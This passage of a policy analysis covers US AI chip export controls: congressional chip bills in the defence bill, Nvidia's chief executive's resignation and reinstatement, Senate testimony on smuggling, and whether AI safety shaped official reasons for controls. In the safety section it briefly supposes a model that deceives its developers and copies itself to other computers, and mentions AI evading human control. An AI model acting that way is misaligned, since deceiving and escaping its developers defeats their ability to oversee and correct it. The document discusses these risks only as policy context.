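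Members of Congress often attach such measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the bill in 2020, and Congress overrode him. A provision is therefore much easier to fight before the two chambers agree on a final text.

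Nvidia and the White House both opposed the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the Act would solve a problem that didn't exist. In November, White House officials urged lawmakers to leave the Act out of the annual defense bill. On December 3, the day he met Trump and Republican senators, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the Act would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Congressional leaders published the final text of the defense bill without the Act on December 7, and Trump announced the H200 sales to China the next day.

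The Senate passed that bill by 77 votes to 20, and Trump signed it a day later, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). The bill included the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology. Congress was evidently willing to limit business with China, but a very large company and the White House opposed the chip measure. The public evidence does not show whose opposition mattered more.

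A few weeks later the administration put a similar condition in its January 2026 rule on the H200, so the White House evidently did not strongly object to putting American buyers first. The main difference is that BIS can change or waive the rule whenever the president wants, whereas only Congress could have repealed the Act.

### Three bills in the 2027 defence bill

By July 2026, senators of both parties were trying again, with three bills instead of one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Banks posted on his website.

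| Bill | What it would do | Who would probably lose most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and give Congress a say in chip exports | Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether anyone has diverted exported chips | Chip companies and their foreign customers |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Foreign equipment makers |

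The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily take the decision on Blackwell exports away from the president. The House version, which the committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would also give Congress 30 days to review proposed licences for less powerful chips, much as it reviews large arms sales. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a tougher policy on China, lists Republicans and Democrats among the sponsors of the Senate bill introduced on April 30.

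The ban is much stronger than the review. Under the review, Congress could block a licence only by passing a resolution, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override any of them. A review would still force officials to explain each sale in advance, which they did not have to do before promising Nvidia the H20 licences.

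Banks presented the bill as support for the president. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says that it "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on the most advanced chips. This description was politically clever and largely accurate, since Trump's policy was not to sell Blackwell chips to China. But the law would have been unnecessary if the president fully intended to keep that policy.

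The version in the Senate's defence bill shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban will last until at least June 2028, when Blackwell will be more than three years old. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in 2025 that China might get the chip once it was outdated, so the law may only guarantee a delay the administration already had in mind. The bill would also leave the H200 under case-by-case review.

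The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's March 2026 text. Under that text, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure, such as "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's data centre. Timing a chip's reply to a signal, the method the AI Diffusion Rule had suggested, would also qualify.

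Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, makes two sensible criticisms. She argues that audits should be random, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the fact that chips are missing, perhaps by borrowing others. She also thinks a year is too long, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines after the first version in May 2025. Commerce could solve both problems by ordering surprise inspections and acting early.

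That depends on whether Commerce wants to do it, because the text gives the department a lot of discretion. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which has to work only "to the maximum extent practicable". Location checks would also not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay where they are. But a reliable record of chip locations would greatly help a bureau with few inspectors, and might settle whether smugglers move 10,000 chips a year or several hundred thousand.

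**The MATCH Act** would affect China's future chip production more than the chips already in China. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, describes its purpose as stopping China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. If it works, Huawei would find it harder to make the millions of chips that Epoch AI thinks possible by 2030. That would protect Nvidia from a future competitor, and American equipment makers would no longer lose orders to foreign rivals subject to looser rules. Commercial and security motives therefore align more closely on this bill than on the other two.

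China objected to all three measures in July, calling American chip restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, while Xi was visiting the United States, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). By then, Nvidia and AMD were reportedly asking the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that the measures would hurt the American chip industry and that Congress should pass a defence bill without them (Tiahrt, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

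The defence bill has moved slowly. On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on it because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed one.

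Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the three measures on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker who had to agree to the measures, and cites a Bloomberg report that leaders might release the final bill within days. Neither chamber had voted on a final text by December 4, so the provisions could still change.

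### Huang's resignation and reinstatement

Scott backed the bills three weeks into a scandal that had made them much easier to defend. Huang resigned on November 12, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). His relationship with the former Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for China matters to export policy because the government was investigating her company while he was advising the president on chip sales.

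Nvidia's board turned down Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on November 23. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Trump took credit for the change. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC. He would not say whether he had called into the meeting, but said he was "represented at the board".

Trump also said that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export compliance. Nvidia's board said that bringing Huang back was best for shareholders, employees and customers.

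Trump took the unusual step of pressing Nvidia to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive, and officials told CBS News that he acted because of economic concerns. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) describes a weekend of planning in which officials offered the company assurances. There was reason for concern, as Nvidia's market value had fallen by more than $2 trillion since its October peak, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the losses affected the savings of millions of Americans.

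The security assurance is harder to defend. A week earlier, the Justice Department had confirmed that it was criminally investigating Megaspeed. A Justice official repeated on December 3 that investigators had no evidence against Huang, which may have been true. But they could not yet know what else they would find, and any prosecutor who later wanted to investigate Nvidia further would have to contradict the president. In this decision at least, the administration put Nvidia's share price ahead of waiting for an answer about security.

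### The questions for Lutnick

Congress has also turned its attention to the officials who were supposed to supervise Nvidia. Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over Commerce's failure to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to an Axios report relayed by the Milwaukee Sun. CBS News reported that Lutnick also faced scrutiny over his connections with Chinese companies and his closeness to Huang. This reporting does not show that these ties influenced how Commerce handled Megaspeed.

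There is reportedly tension between Bessent and Huang's allies, and he has used the H20 as a bargaining tool himself, so he is not a neutral critic. His complaint still has some merit, because Commerce controls proposals to the list and has not publicly explained why it left Megaspeed off.

Lutnick initially agreed to testify on December 10, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee has since asked for December 17. Lutnick says he has nothing to hide and wants a public hearing, but the committee had not agreed to one by December 3 (Ehsan, *I Have Nothing to Hide*, 2026). Lutnick could help answer the question of motive by saying who decided to stop adding companies to the Entity List and whether anyone mentioned the trade talks.

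### Huang's Senate testimony

On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. This reversed what he had said in May 2025, the month Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. Mollman and Feldman reported that when Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

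In his main denial, Huang told the committee he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them and would not do so. He said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that the government had never warned him about its former executive. These statements may all be true, but BIS regulations define knowledge more broadly than belief. A seller can break the rules if it is aware of a high probability of diversion, and investigators can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. Whether Nvidia missed any warning signs before June 2025 therefore matters more than what Huang believed.

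Lawmakers had already questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and said that his testimony differed from Huang's, ABC News reported. At the Senate hearing, Republican Pete Ricketts told Huang that he did not believe a word he said and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors.

Nvidia has made some changes that could reduce its sales. It has appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips and detect smuggling. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might refuse the software. Nvidia could accept lower sales and refuse to supply them, but he did not promise that it would. The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking mandatory everywhere, which would also prevent customers from switching to a competitor with weaker checks.

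The senators disagreed with Huang about legal sales as well as smuggling. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott demanded that the government stop any advanced chips from going to China. When Huang argued that older American chips should be free to compete abroad if the government allowed it, the Republican Katie Britt called his position "totally unacceptable". Yet the measures Scott endorsed that day would not ban the H200, the older chip at the centre of that argument.

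## AI safety among the government's stated reasons

Most of the disputes over the H20, the H200 and Megaspeed were about what the Chinese government might do with American chips. Many people who worry more about what advanced AI could do, no matter who has it, also support chip controls. Their arguments are prominent in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 but hard to find in the export policies before and after it.

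### Security and safety

BIS restricted chips in 2022 mainly to keep a rival state's military and intelligence services behind those of the United States. AI safety means preventing catastrophes caused by AI, whoever builds it. One danger is catastrophic misuse, such as a small group using a model to help make a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they can't correct it or shut it down.

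A Chinese military laboratory using AI to design a better warhead would be a security problem for the United States but not a safety problem, because the system would be doing what its owners want. It would be a safety problem if an American company's model deceived its developers and copied itself to other computers, even if no rival gained anything. China's theft of an American model could be both a security problem and a safety problem.

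AI misuse is fairly easy to present as a national-security risk because governments already treat terrorism as one. Loss of control is harder to present that way because there may be no enemy. Safety and national-security aims can also lead to different export decisions. An official concerned only with China's military has little reason to stop a careless developer in an allied country from buying 100,000 Blackwell chips, but one concerned with safety would want to know how that developer tests its models.

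### The safety case for concentrating computing power

A government can oversee AI developers more easily if there are only a few of them. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are a good means of oversight because officials can detect large data centres, count the chips in them and deny chips to particular users, and because very few companies make the chips.

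BIS started from a similar premise in January 2025, when it wrote that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips and that leading developers were increasing the scale of training severalfold each year. If that continues, a fixed cap on chips becomes stricter with time. With a country's whole allowance of 50,000 H100s, a developer would have needed about 580 days to train a model using 10^27 operations, ten times the rule's threshold. The most ambitious developers would have had to work in the United States or an allied country, or accept American conditions elsewhere. Gibson Dunn described the result as an ecosystem "closely monitored by the United States" and a handful of other countries.

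Concentration can also make theft harder. BIS argued that exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is approved and in an allied country with strong export controls. It thought the risk might be greatest for the largest and newest models. Theft matters for safety because a thief can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't correct or withdraw the stolen copy.

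Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that controls could also give researchers more time to make AI safe. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he focused mostly on security and warned that China might use AI to gain a military advantage. He made more of a safety argument that April in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay about learning how AI models work internally. He thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it for this research before building much more powerful systems.

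A lead in AI improves safety only if the leading developers use the extra time for safety work. A government that wants the largest possible lead, as Jake Sullivan did in 2022, has a reason not to give up any of it for safety. Anthropic did use some of its time for safety when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. But the lead may be much shorter than Amodei hoped, if Raschka's estimate of about three months is right.

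Limits on chips also do little about models that developers can train with little computing power. DeepSeek's training run, for example, fell well below the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warned that their own proposal could centralise power if the controls were badly designed. If only a few companies under one government's influence can build the best AI, the rest of the world has to trust both the companies and the government. Countries that are shut out may be less willing to cooperate on preventing accidents.

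### What the official texts said

The table compares the reasons officials gave for each policy. The rows for May 2025 and November 2026 refer to the press announcements.

| Official text | Military use | Weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance | Loss of control | Market share or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Yes | China's own weapons | Yes | No | No |
| October 2023 rule | Yes | China's own weapons | Yes | No | Civilian trade, as something to protect |
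| January 2025 rule | Yes | Weapons made by non-experts | Yes | At most a hint | US leadership in AI |
| May 2025 withdrawal | No | No | No | No | "Global AI dominance" |
| July 2025 AI Action Plan, on chip exports | Yes | No | No | No | Exports of American AI |
| January 2026 H200 rule | Barred to buyers | Barred to buyers | No | No | US leadership, but not revenue |
| November 2026 rule | No | No | No | No | Adoption of American technology |

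The weapons of mass destruction that the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned in its October 2022 rule were China's. It cited an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years. The rule also gave the concern about surveillance some practical effect by requiring officials reviewing licences to consider the interest in "promoting the observance of human rights throughout the world".

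In October 2023, BIS gave much the same reasons, including military planning and surveillance, though its replies to companies also mentioned protecting civilian trade.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 described the danger in a new way. BIS warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts the instructions and troubleshooting help to make weapons at low cost. It also cited "powerful offensive cyber operations". Anyone could misuse AI in these ways, including people with no connection to a hostile state.

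The rule came closest to mentioning loss of control when it quoted the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national-security memorandum whose full title also refers to fostering AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". According to the passage, "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections. That could mean an AI system escaping its developers' control, which the rule's section on risks does not describe, but it could equally mean a faulty system in a hospital.

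President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI listed the evasion of human control among the dangerous abilities a model might have. The order addressed this risk mainly by requiring American developers to report on their models and safety tests, and in 2024 BIS proposed regulations for those reports. The Biden administration therefore treated loss of control mostly as a matter of domestic policy. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the dispute over the export rule was settled.

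The government also gave commercial reasons alongside safety ones in January 2025. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the rule, warned of weapons of mass destruction and then said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It described the rule as spreading American technology while "keeping frontier training at home". BIS connected the two aims through the Export Control Reform Act, which treats American technological leadership as part of national security, so officials could present a larger market share as a security benefit without departing from the law.

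The safety reasons disappeared in May 2025, when the Trump administration withdrew the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised to keep American technology from adversaries, but did not mention misuse by non-experts or the theft of models. It ended with the aim of "global AI dominance". The guidance issued the same day still mentioned older security concerns about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

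In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan again gave a military reason for chip controls, describing computing power as a source of "novel military capabilities". It also urged the government to export American chips, models and software to friendly countries so that they would not turn to rivals. Elsewhere, the plan called for research on controlling AI systems and for government testing of advanced models for cyber and weapons risks. The administration did not use these safety concerns as reasons to limit chip exports, though it had not rejected them.

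In its January 2026 H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" and did not give revenue as a reason for the rule. It barred buyers from using the chips for military purposes or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The word "safety" appears only once in the rule, in a description of the standards that independent laboratories check products against. The bureau told the press that the laboratories would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the rule requires them to confirm only technical specifications such as processing power and memory bandwidth.

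The November 2026 rule on remote access is supposed to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. People who work on AI safety usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and worry that nobody could control it. BIS used the term for chips and servers that companies already sell.

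Johnson sees the rule as a sign of growing concern about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design, but neither appears in the passages he quotes. In its announcement, BIS spoke of national security in general terms and of promoting American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". The announcement is only three paragraphs long, so its omissions are weak evidence of the reasoning in the 132-page rule.

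### A main reason or an added one

Safety was not among the reasons for the first controls. Morrison Foerster describes all the rules since 2022 as part of a geopolitical effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power for advanced AI. This description fits most of the rules, and only the January 2025 rule could plausibly be an exception.

Even there, the rule's design suggests that safety came second. BIS exempted open-weight models, although a non-expert seeking help with a biological weapon could download an open model much more easily than steal a closed one. The rule also sorted countries by their relations with the United States and their risk of diversion, and developers from the 18 allied countries could train models in those countries without testing them for dangerous abilities. In its announcement, BIS promised access to companies that accepted "safety and security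 mitigations", but the conditions for data centres dealt mainly with theft, diversion and Chinese equipment.

For example, the rule included a warning to cloud companies, reproduced by AGORA. If a customer from outside the allied group wanted to train a model powerful enough to come under the controls, the cloud company was to ask whether the customer planned to export it, but was not told to ask what the model could do.

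There are two good replies to this. Export law generally does not cover published information, so BIS may have had little power over open models, and the best closed models were probably more dangerous than open ones at the time. BIS also accepted considerable diplomatic trouble to apply the rule to nearly every country, which would have been excessive if it had cared only about chips sent directly to China's military. However, BIS gave another central reason for the worldwide requirement, which was that chips can reach China through almost any country. Safety concerns probably had the most influence on the controls on model weights, since those addressed the danger of the wrong people obtaining a powerful model. Elsewhere in the rule, they mainly supported restrictions that BIS also wanted for other reasons.

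### The conditions left after 2025

Protection against theft was weakened the most of the three benefits in the safety case, because BIS never enforced the controls on model weights and then repealed them.

The conditions for H200 buyers in China still provide some protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits the transfer of model weights and forbids companies that rent out the chips from giving military and other prohibited users remote access to any algorithm trained on those chips. These conditions could reduce deliberate misuse by the Chinese state if buyers keep their promises. They would not prevent an accident, because an approved company can train as powerful a model as its chips allow without testing it.

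The limits on Blackwell chips for China and on remote access have more effect on the number of developers who can train the largest models. Outside China and the other countries under an arms embargo, no general limit remains on how much computing power a company can gather. The AI Action Plan recommended location checks on chips, which Congress may soon require, but these checks would not show what a chip is training.

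### Whether safety needs to be a stated reason

Blocking chip sales to China keeps those chips from being used to train dangerous models there, whatever reason the government gave. If fewer developers and a longer lead make AI safer, a control meant to hold back China's army can provide both. The November 2026 rule is good evidence for this view. The administration promoted it as a measure against the evasion of security controls, but it limits Chinese companies' remote access more tightly than the AI Diffusion Rule did and covers most commercial training as well as military work.

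Officials also had reasons not to talk about safety. A BIS official worried about an AI catastrophe would have to describe it as a matter of national security or foreign policy, the only grounds the law allows. After January 2025, anyone in the administration who wanted chip controls for safety reasons also had a political incentive to talk about China instead. Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris that February that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and in June the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

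A safety benefit is easy to trade away when nobody in government is defending it. When critics said the H20 would help China's military, officials at least answered that the chip was weak or that Huawei had an equivalent. BIS gave no answer about theft when it withdrew the protections for model weights. Similarly, the conditions on the H200 restrict the military users whom critics of the sale had warned about, but not how civilian companies develop their models.

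Putting safety in an official text would not ensure that later decisions take it into account. The AI Diffusion Rule explained the dangers of misuse and theft in detail, but the next administration dropped it within four months without disputing those dangers. Security concerns had more influence in October 2025, when Trump considered offering Blackwell chips to China, because his senior advisers defended them. No comparable official is known to have opposed a chip sale because of the danger of losing control of AI.

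The licensing procedure doesn't make anyone responsible for considering AI accidents, which are not among the risks for which Defense, Energy and State review applications. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities but has no vote on export licences.
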